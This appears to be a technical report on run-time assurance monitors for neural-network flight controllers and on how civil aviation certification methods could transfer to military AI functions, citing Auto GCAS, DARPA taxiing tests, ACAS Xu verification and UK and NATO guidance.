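Suppose a drone under a network's control is flying head-on towards another aircraft at the same height, and the two are closing at 120 metres per second. The backup climbs at 10 metres per second, and the drone has to be 150 metres higher than the other aircraft when they pass. It takes 1 second to read and check the sensors, 0.5 seconds for the monitor and switch to act, 1.5 seconds for the drone to begin climbing, and 15 seconds to climb 150 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the aircraft are at least this far apart:

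(1 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 15) s × 120 m/s = 2,160 m

| Change to the example | Time needed | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 s | 2,160 m |
| The aircraft close at 200 m/s | 18 s | 3,600 m |
| The network was descending at 5 m/s, so the drone loses 15 m before it climbs | 19.5 s | 2,340 m |
| The sensor may overstate the distance by 200 m | 18 s | 2,360 m |

If the monitor waited until the aircraft were 2,000 metres apart, the drone would gain only about 137 metres. It would not yet have broken a limit, but the backup could no longer prevent it from doing so. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish states in which the aircraft has not yet broken a limit from safe states, in which the controller can still keep it within its limits.

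*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that some common switching rules ignore this difference. One rule predicts where the untrusted controller will take the aircraft over a fixed period and switches if that path includes a violation. In the drone example, a five-second prediction would trigger the switch at about 600 metres. After the three seconds of delays, the drone would have two seconds left, in which it would climb 20 metres.

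A safer rule is to switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves the region from which the backup is certain to recover. This makes the monitor more cautious than necessary, because it would take over at 2,160 metres even if the network had already begun a turn that would avoid the other aircraft. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find less cautious rules, but someone then has to verify those rules.

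The monitor can also adjust the network's command instead of replacing it. If the drone must climb at 10 metres per second or faster and the network commands 4, the monitor raises the command to 10, but it leaves a command of 12 alone. The safety filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A is a monitor of this kind.

### What has to be assured instead

The monitor's task doesn't get harder as the network gets larger. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers also don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the network. This let the X-62A's engineers swap agents quickly.

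In return, they have to prove more about the rest of the system. In the drone example, they must show that the sensor detects the other aircraft early enough and that the trigger distance covers the highest closing speed. The drone must be able to climb at 10 metres per second when it is heavy and the air is hot.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, list what current civil practice would require if the monitor, switch and backup had to meet level A:

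- Developers must assure the learned function to at least level C, and can use this reduction only once in a design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but they are unsure whether the other two are feasible for neural networks. The second condition is especially hard to meet because engineers must define failure in a way the monitor can check in flight.

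Where engineers draw the boundary around the network also affects what the monitor can catch. Suppose the network's software shrinks and brightens each camera image, and the monitor uses the processed images to save computing time. If the software erases a small aircraft, both the network and the monitor will miss it. Engineers then have to assure that software to the monitor's level or give the monitor its own feed from the camera.

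The monitor also protects only against hazards for which someone has set a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) uses a hazard analysis to identify safety constraints for a learned autopilot in formation flight. The run-time assurance system it describes prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. But an aircraft could satisfy both constraints and still run out of fuel, so the list of hazards needs as much scrutiny as the monitor's code.

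The network's quality still matters even with a good monitor. The backup will sometimes fail, so the more often the network makes a dangerous error, the more often the aircraft is left unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance doesn't replace some confidence in the main controller.

### A monitor that has saved pilots

The US Air Force has used this architecture on F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the jet would have lost that height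 in about three seconds.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. It lists the system's design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The system is designed to act later than a human pilot normally would, because needless interventions would spoil missions and make pilots switch it off. In one study, a pilot said that a single mistake by such a system would probably be enough for pilots to turn it off.

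Auto GCAS is good evidence that an automatic system can take control of a fighter in an emergency and that pilots will accept it. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because it contains no machine learning and backs up a trained human, who rarely flies towards the ground by mistake. A network might approach the limits many times in one flight. The number of pilots saved also doesn't show how often the system failed to act when it should have.

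The ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor because it doesn't move and engineers can store a map of it on the aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes NASA's work to extend the same approach from F-16s to small drones and light aeroplanes, and from avoiding the ground to avoiding other aircraft as well.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

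In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace and three partners added run-time assurance to Boeing's taxiing system. Asaadi and colleagues had calculated the probability that the aircraft was near the centreline. Collins instead used several conventional estimates of the aircraft's position (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

The preferred estimate came from adding up the aircraft's movements, measured by GPS. Small errors accumulate, so a sideways speed error of 0.05 metres per second becomes a position error of 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. A conventional image-processing program therefore looked for the painted centreline and used it to correct the GPS position. If neither source was available, the system relied on acceleration sensors, whose errors grow faster. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position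 error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence and ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. The command depended on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down gave the network time to produce a correct estimate and left more room to stop. For example, an aircraft that points 3 degrees away from the centreline at 10 metres per second, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, travels 25 metres and drifts 1.3 metres sideways before stopping. At half the speed, it travels 6.25 metres and drifts 0.3 metres.

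Collins tested the monitors with networks it had deliberately trained badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. This shows the architecture can catch a large, lasting fault, but Cofer's presentation gives no rates for missed faults or unnecessary stops.

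The team used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses estimates and commands, along with a proof that the software was correct. Such a proof can show that the software orders a stop whenever the estimated position is beyond the limit. It can't show that the estimate is right, so the sensors need separate evidence.

### A collision-avoidance network in flight

Collins later monitored a Boeing network that planned routes around other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) appears to describe the same network. Boeing demonstrated that network on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in Washington state in 2021.

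The network has two hidden layers of 256 units each. Its eight inputs include the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distance between them. Boeing trained it by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulator, over about a million encounters that represented three years of flying. The simulated aircraft could turn at only 3 degrees per second, while the real one could manage 5. At 60 metres per second, these rates give turning radii of about 1,150 and 690 metres, so the real aircraft could fly any turn that the network planned at that speed.

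In more than 10,000 further simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the 2% failure rate is too high for the network to work alone and that it needs a safety layer. But most failures began with the two aircraft so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup that takes over at that point would face the same problem, so the safety layer has to act earlier to prevent many of these cases.

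Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes how the monitored system worked:

1. A receiver picked up the position that the other aircraft broadcast by radio.
2. When the two aircraft were at risk of coming too close, the network and a conventional backup each planned a route.
3. The monitor predicted the other aircraft's path and checked whether each route would stay far enough away from it.
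4. A selector chose a route, and the aircraft's control software flew it.

Checking a route is easier than planning one, because the monitor only has to compare the two aircraft's predicted positions over time. Boeing's network planned 400 seconds ahead. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers 40 kilometres in that time and may turn long before then, so the monitor has to repeat the check as new positions arrive.

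The demonstrations included encounters from various directions, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that the flight demonstration used run-time assurance to guarantee that the system had no unintended behaviour. That guarantee can cover only the behaviour the monitor checks, and it holds only if the other aircraft broadcasts its position and flies roughly as predicted. Cofer's 2023 presentation doesn't give the number of encounters flown or how often the backup took over.

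#### What formal verification found

Cofer, Osipychev and a third researcher also analysed Boeing's network with Marabou, a program that searches for inputs for which a network breaks a stated rule, or proves that none exist in a given range. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away when another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But when an oncoming aircraft was already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn the aircraft away from it. A monitor can measure that distance without access to the network's weights, but it would have to act before the aircraft came that close.

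Much other research in this area uses networks based on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for large drones. Boeing's network learned by trial and error, but researchers train these networks to imitate the ACAS X tables. The tables can be too large for a drone's computer, and a network can approximate them in far less memory.

As with the cruise-altitude network, engineers can check the network's answers against a known calculation, but it may still give bad advice between table entries. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each piece of advice would be safe and searched for cases in which a network gave that advice outside those regions. They found thousands of unsafe cases in networks trained on a simplified system.

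Researchers have verified about 50 safety properties of ACAS Xu networks, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* by Genin, Papusha and colleagues. One is that the network should not raise an alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Such a property concerns a single output, but an encounter involves a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A network could therefore give reasonable advice each second and still lead the aircraft into a collision.

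Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, addressed this by calculating every way an encounter could develop. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, collisions became possible in some encounters. As with DARPA's conditional evidence, a monitor could check in flight whether the aircraft stay within the bounds and switch to the backup when they don't. Proof and monitoring therefore work well together for small networks with a few numerical inputs, but much less well for networks that interpret images.

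### Where a monitor falls short

#### Seeing the hazard independently

A monitor needs information about the hazard that doesn't depend on the network. If a network searches camera images for other aircraft and misses a glider, it produces no output for the monitor to check. The monitor needs another way to detect the glider, such as radar or a radio signal from it. If that method were reliable enough, the aircraft might not need the network. Cofer similarly asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

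A monitor can be less capable than the network, because detecting that an aircraft is about to leave the runway takes less precision than steering it smoothly along the centreline. The operator can also limit where the aircraft flies. In airspace where every aircraft has to broadcast its position, a radio receiver can act as the independent sensor, although it won't detect birds or aircraft whose transmitters are broken.

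Another option is a monitor that detects images unlike the training data. But Fenn and colleagues point out that many such monitors are themselves learned, so engineers have to assure a second network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* found that a single learned component can't recognise its own wrong answer on an ordinary image it hasn't seen before. Its example design therefore has three channels, each with a camera and its own learned runway-perception system, and conventional software compares their results. This helps when one channel makes a mistake, but if low sun misleads two channels in the same way, the comparison may favour the wrong answer.

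#### No safe place to switch to

An aircraft can often stop while taxiing, but not in the air. During takeoff, it is soon going too fast to stop on the runway. Just before landing in fog, a conventional backup may be unable to find the runway either, so the aircraft has to climb away, which takes height, engine power and fuel. Even stopping while taxiing is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway, so Cofer's team tried to avoid unnecessary stops.

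Operators can deal with some of these cases in advance. They might let the network guide an approach only while the aircraft is high enough to climb away, and require a pilot to see the runway before the aircraft descends further. This makes the safety argument much stronger, but the network can no longer help with the last part of a landing in fog, where it might have been most useful.

#### False alarms and dangerous switches

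An unnecessary takeover interrupts the flight and may create a new hazard. Suppose a monitor makes one decision a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000. It would take over unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours. If each takeover is a climb with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a collision with a third aircraft, the monitor would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. Reducing this to 10⁻⁹ per hour would require limiting unnecessary takeovers to one every 10,000 hours.

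Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor act later, as they did with Auto GCAS, but this leaves less time to recover from a real emergency. Switching controllers could also overstress the aircraft, for example if the network has banked it steeply to the left and the backup immediately commands a hard right turn. Frequent switching back and forth could be worse than leaving either controller in charge. Engineers can limit both problems by blending the commands and requiring the aircraft to stay well inside the limits for some time before the network regains control.

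#### Several monitors at once

More monitors can cover more hazards, but their responses may conflict. If a drone is flying low over a ridge with another aircraft just above it, a ground monitor would make it climb and a traffic monitor would make it descend. ASTM's standard allows several independent run-time assurance systems on one aircraft only if they don't compete to control the same output. Otherwise, engineers have to combine the monitors and decide in advance which hazard takes priority. They then have to test the combinations, and the number of these grows quickly. Ten monitors that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations.

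### How far each side can rely on it

ASTM's standard gives civil applicants a common design and vocabulary, but it doesn't guarantee approval. It offers guidance on producing evidence for the authority and leaves the required level of assurance to the usual safety assessment. It covers drones of all sizes and may suit some parts of crewed aircraft, but it doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software. In the 2017 edition, ASTM expected the method to become one acceptable means of compliance, but required the applicant and the authority to agree on its use.

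The standard also treats the network as completely unassured, while Fenn and colleagues read civil practice as requiring level C for the network even behind a level A monitor. On that reading, the monitor can reduce but not eliminate the evidence required about the network on an airliner. Following the first issue of the draft civil standard could in principle produce the level C evidence for a frozen, supervised network, but not for one trained by reinforcement learning, such as Boeing's.

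Civil drones are a more realistic starting point, because a small drone can often land or cut its motors without hurting anyone. NASA has tested such functions on small drones for flights over cities. Ancel (2024) describes a system that runs independently of an unassured autopilot and estimates the risk during flight. If necessary, it starts an emergency response, either automatically or through the pilot.

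Military programmes can use run-time assurance sooner than civil ones because they have more backups to choose from. A test aircraft can carry a safety pilot, as the X-62A did, and over an empty range a programme might accept crashing an uncrewed aircraft as the last backup. Independent protection also makes the software less critical under MIL-STD-882E's software criticality index, and an official can accept the remaining risk.

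The evidence for a permanent military approval is less mature. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes neural network controllers as difficult or impossible to certify under MIL-HDBK-516C. It examines how assurance arguments could address the handbook's criteria for a controller with a safety filter. This is a research example, and an airworthiness authority would still have to agree to the tailored criteria.

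Combat also makes the monitor's task harder. An enemy can jam GPS or send false position signals, which deprives the monitor of trusted inputs. A monitor that turns an aircraft away from the ground too early to prevent a crash may expose it to a missile. Hobbs and Li therefore recommend letting operators adjust the system's risk tolerance to suit the mission. Each setting changes when the backup takes over, so engineers have to show that the aircraft can still recover at the least cautious setting a commander may choose.

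## What can defence take from civil aviation?

Britain's Military Aviation Authority already recommends conventional monitors for learned functions, and it refers designers to civil documents for much of the other evidence. Its first advice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), didn't mention monitors. The civil standards it listed, such as DO-178C, contained no AI-specific guidance. The advice required developers to show that AI in safety-critical functions was reliable and robust and had fail-safe modes, to a degree that depended on the hazard. No suitable AI standard existed, so the existing rules stayed in force, and a developer who couldn't comply with them had to base a safety case on rigorous trials and testing.

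### Civil guidance in British military rules

The Military Aviation Authority replaced this advice in October 2025 with *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), and now lists the old notice among its *Withdrawn MAA regulatory notices (RN)*. The new notice refers applicants to the second issue of EASA's concept paper and the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324. It adds two sources from outside the civil authorities: a set of objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learned component.

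None of these documents is binding. For a certified aircraft, the applicant uses a Military Certification Review Item to propose how to assure the learned part, and the authority has to agree. EASA gives its own concept paper force in much the same way, one project at a time.

For early applications, the Military Aviation Authority recommends supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, with a frozen model and a defined operational design domain. These limits resemble those in the draft civil standard, but the authority's notice does not rule out uses above level C. The authority also wants designers to make the learned component less critical, for example by adding monitors built with traditional techniques.

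It is more cautious about adaptive systems, which it expects to be very hard to certify until people better understand how to assure them. It doesn't forbid them, and an uncertified drone could carry one if the operator makes up for the missing assurance with a safety net, a manual override, a kill switch or limits on where the drone flies.

The authority suggests that a learned function replacing a person or older software may only need to be "globally at least equivalent". If this means equivalent on average, the new function could pass despite being worse in some conditions. Suppose the old method misses 2% of aircraft by day and by night, and the new one misses 0.5% by day and 5% by night. If a quarter of flights are at night, the new method misses about 1.6% overall and passes. In a military campaign with more than a third of flights at night, it would miss more aircraft than the old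 method.

The 2025 notice also corrects the earlier emphasis on trials. The authority now says that a learned function can't feasibly be tested in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing can't replace disciplined development. It asks operators to keep looking for evidence against the safety case once the function is in service.

The 2025 notice also asks designers to consider the five ethical principles in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the Ministry of Defence's policy for all defence AI. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Military Aviation Authority considers reliability especially relevant to air safety. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible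 military AI*.

The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. Teams that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. They should also adapt their existing assurance processes instead of duplicating them. For aircraft, the technical detail therefore has to come from the Military Aviation Authority and the civil documents it cites.

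### EASA's objectives on a tanker aircraft

Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), applied EASA's objectives to a camera system that would help with air-to-air refuelling, in which a tanker passes fuel to another aircraft in flight. Two of her supervisors, Dmitriev and Holzapfel, had worked out how to develop a level D learned system under existing standards.

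She compared five military functions and rejected four. Formation flying and missile avoidance would use reinforcement learning, which EASA's guidance didn't cover. A failure in missile warning or in a drone's recognition of ground targets could endanger the mission but not the flight. She therefore chose the remaining function partly because of the civil method's limits, and it fits that method better than most military functions would.

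On the tanker, an operator steers a rigid boom into the fuel intake of the receiving aircraft. The proposed system would help as follows:

1. A camera takes at least ten images a second, and conventional software shrinks them.
2. A neural network finds the receiving aircraft and identifies its type.
3. Conventional software tracks the aircraft, and a second network locates points on it, such as the wingtips and tail.
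4. Conventional software uses the stored geometry of that type to calculate where the intake is, and displays a correction to the left, right, up or down.

The operator decides whether to follow the correction, so the system is at EASA's AI Level 1. Capdevila Llompart also outlined a version that steers the boom by itself, but the guidance did not cover this.

#### The hazard classes

She identified ten ways in which the system could fail. Nine are minor, because the operator is trained to align the boom by eye.

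| Function | Learned parts | Worst failure she lists | Class | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track the receiving aircraft | Both networks | The operator has to align the boom by eye | Minor | D |
| Calculate and display corrections | None | A wrong correction looks right | Major | C |
| Monitor the system | None | Fault warnings are missing or false | Minor | D |

It is doubtful that level D is enough for the networks. The listed failures of the first function are that it stops working, reports an aircraft that isn't there, or misses one that is. The list omits a misplaced wingtip and a wrongly identified type, although Capdevila Llompart notes elsewhere that the wrong type makes the guidance wrong. Either error would make the conventional software calculate a wrong correction, which is the failure classed as major. That class already takes into account that the operator may notice.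 Under the usual rules, the networks would therefore need level C unless something else independently caught their errors.

This matters because she relies on level D to argue that the networks could follow her supervisors' method and meet conventional standards.

Her requirements have a related gap. They include 95% accuracy in detecting and identifying aircraft and a maximum delay of half a second, but no limit on the error in the position of the intake. A system could meet them all while placing every intake half a metre too far left.

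#### What fitted, and what did not

Many of EASA's objectives transferred easily, including describing the users and their tasks, dividing the system into functions, assessing the hazards, and defining the conditions of use by distance, angle, light and weather. Data collection was easy to plan because an air force can photograph its own fleet. To explain its advice, the system would show the operator an enlarged view of the receiving aircraft with the detected points marked.

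The study didn't involve building or training a network. The objectives for measuring a network's performance, checking how well it handles new inputs and comparing the trained and installed versions were left for future work. The study shows that the civil objectives make sense for a military function, but not that a military function can meet the hardest of them.

She concludes that civil guidance is necessary but not sufficient, and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, to fill six gaps.

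| Civil topic | Military gap | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Aircraft have several roles, so no single description fits | Separate treatment of general avionics, mission systems and weapon systems |
| Safety assessment | The mission may justify more risk | Guidance on the trade-off, with MIL-STD-882E where civil limits are out of reach |
| Information security | An enemy attacks the model or its data | Protection against poisoned data and other attacks |
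| Ethics | The law of war applies | Guidelines based on NATO's principles |
| Learning assurance | Data are secret, or the enemy has them | Rules for secret data and for training on enemy behaviour |
| Human factors | Mission operators work alongside pilots | New displays and perhaps new levels of autonomy |

The most useful part of the proposal is that general avionics would follow the civil approach, which limits the new military rules to the functions that need them. The case for some of the other additions is less direct. The gaps they address come mostly from general reasoning about military aviation, because the refuelling system uses the air force's own data, faces no enemy and releases no weapon.

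Capdevila Llompart suggests federated learning for secret data. Each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server averages these changes and returns an improved model. This protects the data but makes civil learning assurance harder, because no single auditor can compare all the images and labels with the requirements. Each participating authority would have to audit its own data and trust the others' findings.

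### How a civil code becomes a NATO standard

NATO has already adapted a civil code to cover uncrewed aircraft. Its *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*, or STANAG 4671, sets a baseline for their design and construction. Participating countries agree to adopt it in their national standards, but may record reservations. According to Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, the standard is based on CS-23, EASA's rules for small aeroplanes. Australia accepts the third edition for fixed-wing drones if the applicant also meets some national requirements.

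EASA has already written a special condition that adds its machine-learning guidance to CS-23. A military authority could attach a similar condition to STANAG 4671 and change only the parts that don't suit military use. This would be quicker than negotiating a completely new agreement. However, as the reservations and national additions to STANAG 4671 show, a shared NATO text doesn't oblige one country to accept another's approval.

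Work on a military standard for AI was at an early stage when Capdevila Llompart finished her thesis in November 2023. A NATO industry group was preparing a certification standard for responsible AI and planned to test it on six applications. Experts involved told her that none was a safety-critical airborne system. EICACS, a European Union project on air combat, was due to examine the airworthiness of AI functions, and she expected it to use the civil standard. The European forum that harmonises military airworthiness rules had not yet started work on AI.

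*Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for writing a military standard. They base a first draft on MIL-HDBK-516C, DO-178C, European military rules and EASA's AI papers, then compare it with further documents to find overlaps, contradictions and omissions. They find that existing standards are well developed mainly for supervised systems with low criticality and little autonomy.

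A trial of the method compared the draft requirements with an international report about trustworthy AI and found that the draft didn't cover updates to a model in service or people's tendency to rely on the model too much. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to find missing topics, but not to find out whether the requirements work, because it doesn't require anyone to apply them to an aircraft.

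### Where civil methods come under strain

#### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Suppose a network misreads one test image in 1,000. A civil applicant can use this result to predict the network's errors in service if the aircraft encounters similar images about as often as they appeared in the test. But an enemy who discovers which images fool the network can present them every time, and the network will then almost always be wrong, even though the test result was correct.

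Formal proof helps only a little. A proof that a network's output stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2% doesn't cover a strip of tape that changes a few pixels completely. Capdevila Llompart reports that well-placed tape can fool such systems. She also describes how an enemy could query a network, build a copy from its answers, and use the copy to prepare an attack.

The civil method fails to predict error rates here, but its controls on data still work, and they matter more in military use. If an enemy slips mislabelled vehicles into both the training and the test images, an independent check of the labels may find them, and records of the data used in each version show which aircraft carry an affected model.

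Defence can also use civil cybersecurity standards for aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority includes in its existing framework. These standards protect the system from intruders but can't stop an enemy from painting a misleading pattern on a truck. To guard against that, a programme needs testers who try to fool the network and a second sensor that the same trick doesn't affect.

#### Conditions that nobody can list

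The operational design domain works well for refuelling because both crews cooperate and choose when to start. The proposed system operates in clear visibility, with the receiving aircraft within 20 metres, and the operator can switch it off in haze.

Developers can't choose a missile-warning system's operating conditions in this way. The enemy decides when to fire and may use a missile that the developers have never seen. Developers can add synthetic images, but these show only what somebody thought to simulate.

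The civil method needs tailoring for this use. The programme can define the domain by what it has tested, such as particular missiles, backgrounds and weather, and extend it with new evidence. The Military Aviation Authority requires the safety case to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk, so the commander should be able to see which threats the evidence covers. If the mission goes beyond those threats, civil evidence gives no assurance and an official has to accept the unknown risk.

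#### Frequent retraining

A squadron could receive a new frozen model every month, but civil practice requires assurance for each version. If an enemy changes its radar signals monthly and approval takes three months, the approved model is always out of date.

Programmes can shorten approval by agreeing in advance which changes they may make, which tests every version must pass, and which monitor stays the same. They also need fresh images for the final check, because the version that scores best in earlier tests may have been lucky. Suppose developers train 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 2%, and test each on 1,000 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will typically show an error rate of about 1.2% by luck alone. Developers who report that figure will underestimate the true rate by about 40%.

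The civil requirement for assurance therefore still applies, but its timetable needs to be adapted for defence. A modest change to a monitored function could go through a short, agreed set of tests. A change to the inputs, the aircraft's role or the monitor would need a fuller review.

#### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Civil guidance may cover only part of a military system. In Capdevila Llompart's missile-defence example, one part learns from labelled data to recognise missiles in infrared images, so EASA's guidance covers it. The other part learns by trial and error to propose manoeuvres and release flares, and the guidance she used doesn't cover that kind of learning.

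Civil methods still apply to much of the second part. Engineers can assess what a bad manoeuvre would do, freeze the agent, check that the installed version matches the trained one, and use a monitor to keep the aircraft within its limits. Civil methods do not work for the training, which depends on the reward and the simulator instead of labelled examples. EASA's proposed third issue may eventually help, but a military programme that needs such an agent now has to write its own requirements for the reward and the simulator.

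#### When doing nothing also costs lives

If the refuelling system fails, the operator can switch it off and continue by eye. A missile-avoidance system has no equally safe fallback, because the missile is still approaching. Capdevila Llompart argues that such a system could use more of the aircraft's manoeuvring range than civil rules would allow, since a missile hit would be worse.

The argument is right for a real missile, but the system will also respond to false alarms. Suppose an evasive manoeuvre has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the aircraft, and reduces the chance of loss to a real missile from 30% to 10%. If *r* is the proportion of alarms that are real, manoeuvring saves more aircraft than it loses when:

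0.20 × *r* > 0.001, so *r* > 0.005

At least one alarm in 200 must therefore be real. That may be likely in a war zone, but on a peacetime transport flight almost every alarm will be false, and the manoeuvre would cause more losses than it prevents. This is consistent with Capdevila Llompart's suggestion to disable the system in civil airspace.

Defence can use the civil hazard assessment, because engineers still need to know how often the missile-avoidance manoeuvre itself causes harm. The acceptance rule needs adapting, because a fixed limit on that harm doesn't count the deaths the system prevents. Military officials can weigh the harm against the deaths prevented, but they need accurate figures for false alarms as well as for missiles avoided.

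### Would civil rigour slow the military down?

The objection has some force. The draft civil standard is late, stops at level C and excludes reinforcement learning, so an air force that waited for it would go without useful functions while an enemy fielded them. Assurance also costs money, and the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free". The ministry wants to introduce JSP 936 gradually to avoid accidentally holding back research and the development of new capabilities.

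According to the Military Aviation Authority (2026), British military regulation should be agile enough to suit each aircraft and its use. But where military activity is exempt from civil law, safety should be at least as good as that law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable.

Supporters of civil methods reply that using them avoids rework. The A400M transport aircraft first gained a civil certificate from EASA, and the military authorities then added requirements for tasks such as aerial refuelling. Capdevila Llompart expects the same sequence to save time and money for learned functions, but she gives no figures. She also reports that the A400M's unusual features led to many military review items and that civil and military matters were hard to separate. Delgado-Aguilera Jurado and colleagues say that inconsistent certification has delayed work on autonomous air combat, but they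 give no figures either.

The reply is most convincing for steps that are easy at the start of a project and much harder later. A team that sets aside whole flights for testing from the first day keeps an independent test set with almost no extra work. If it trains on images from all its flights, it has to fly again to get one. Similarly, leaving room for a second sensor on a new drone is much cheaper than redesigning the drone when the authority asks for an independent monitor.

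Other civil work can wait. A prototype that may be cancelled in six months doesn't need a full set of level C documents or qualified training tools, as long as it flies over an empty range with a dependable backup. It still needs data records, stated conditions of use, a hazard assessment and a protected test set, because the programme will have to use them if the prototype succeeds.

JSP 936 allows this order of work by letting teams plan a route to compliance when they can't yet meet a requirement. The plan should name the missing evidence and set a date or a number of flying hours by which the team must produce it. Without such a limit, an aircraft approved as an experiment could enter service on the same evidence.

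## What can civil aviation take from defence?

If a military programme flies a machine-learned function before any civil operator does, it could pass on its tools, its flight records or its approval to civil aviation. Tools transfer most easily, because a civil applicant can run them on its own aircraft and check the results. Flight records count as evidence only under strict conditions, and a civil authority can make little use of an approval if it can't examine the evidence behind it.

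### Tools that serve both sides

Civil aviation and defence have already used several of the same tools, though it is often hard to tell which side had them first. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* matches NASA's tools to EASA's early objectives for machine learning. Some of its examples use TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network that researchers also tested in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

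One of the tools, Prophecy, looks for a condition on a network's input that would guarantee a certain output, then tries to prove that it does. A monitor called R2U2 can check in flight whether the condition holds. NASA was also working with Boeing on a version of Prophecy that would attach a measure of confidence to each TaxiNet output. Another tool, AdvoCATE, helps engineers build safety cases and trace how a design change affects them. NASA demonstrated it in 2021 on networks used to follow a runway centreline. AdvoCATE's technical contact was Ewen Denney, who had helped develop the assurance measure for DARPA's taxiing aircraft.

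According to Brat, Assured Autonomy also used NASA's work on run-time monitoring. There, a civil agency's work helped a defence programme, so it isn't evidence that a defence-funded tool moved into civil certification. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is a clearer case of transfer from defence, because NASA extended its approach to small drones and light aeroplanes. The architecture carried over, but engineers had to work out new limits for light aeroplanes, which climb much less steeply than an F-16.

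Defence also takes ideas from civil aviation. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a two-day meeting in 2021 on certifying autonomous naval aircraft. The FAA and NASA attended, along with the US armed services, manufacturers and universities. The group took its definitions from ASTM, and its background material included EASA's papers on neural networks. It agreed on a framework for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a neural network to find a refuelling hose, and a military working group on AI endorsed the framework. The FAA's attendance didn't make it civil policy.

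A tool that works well in research still needs civil acceptance before an applicant can rely on its output in place of another check. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance and refers developers to its section on tool qualification. An applicant who used a proof from Prophecy to leave out some tests would probably have to show that Prophecy doesn't report false proofs.

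### When earlier service counts

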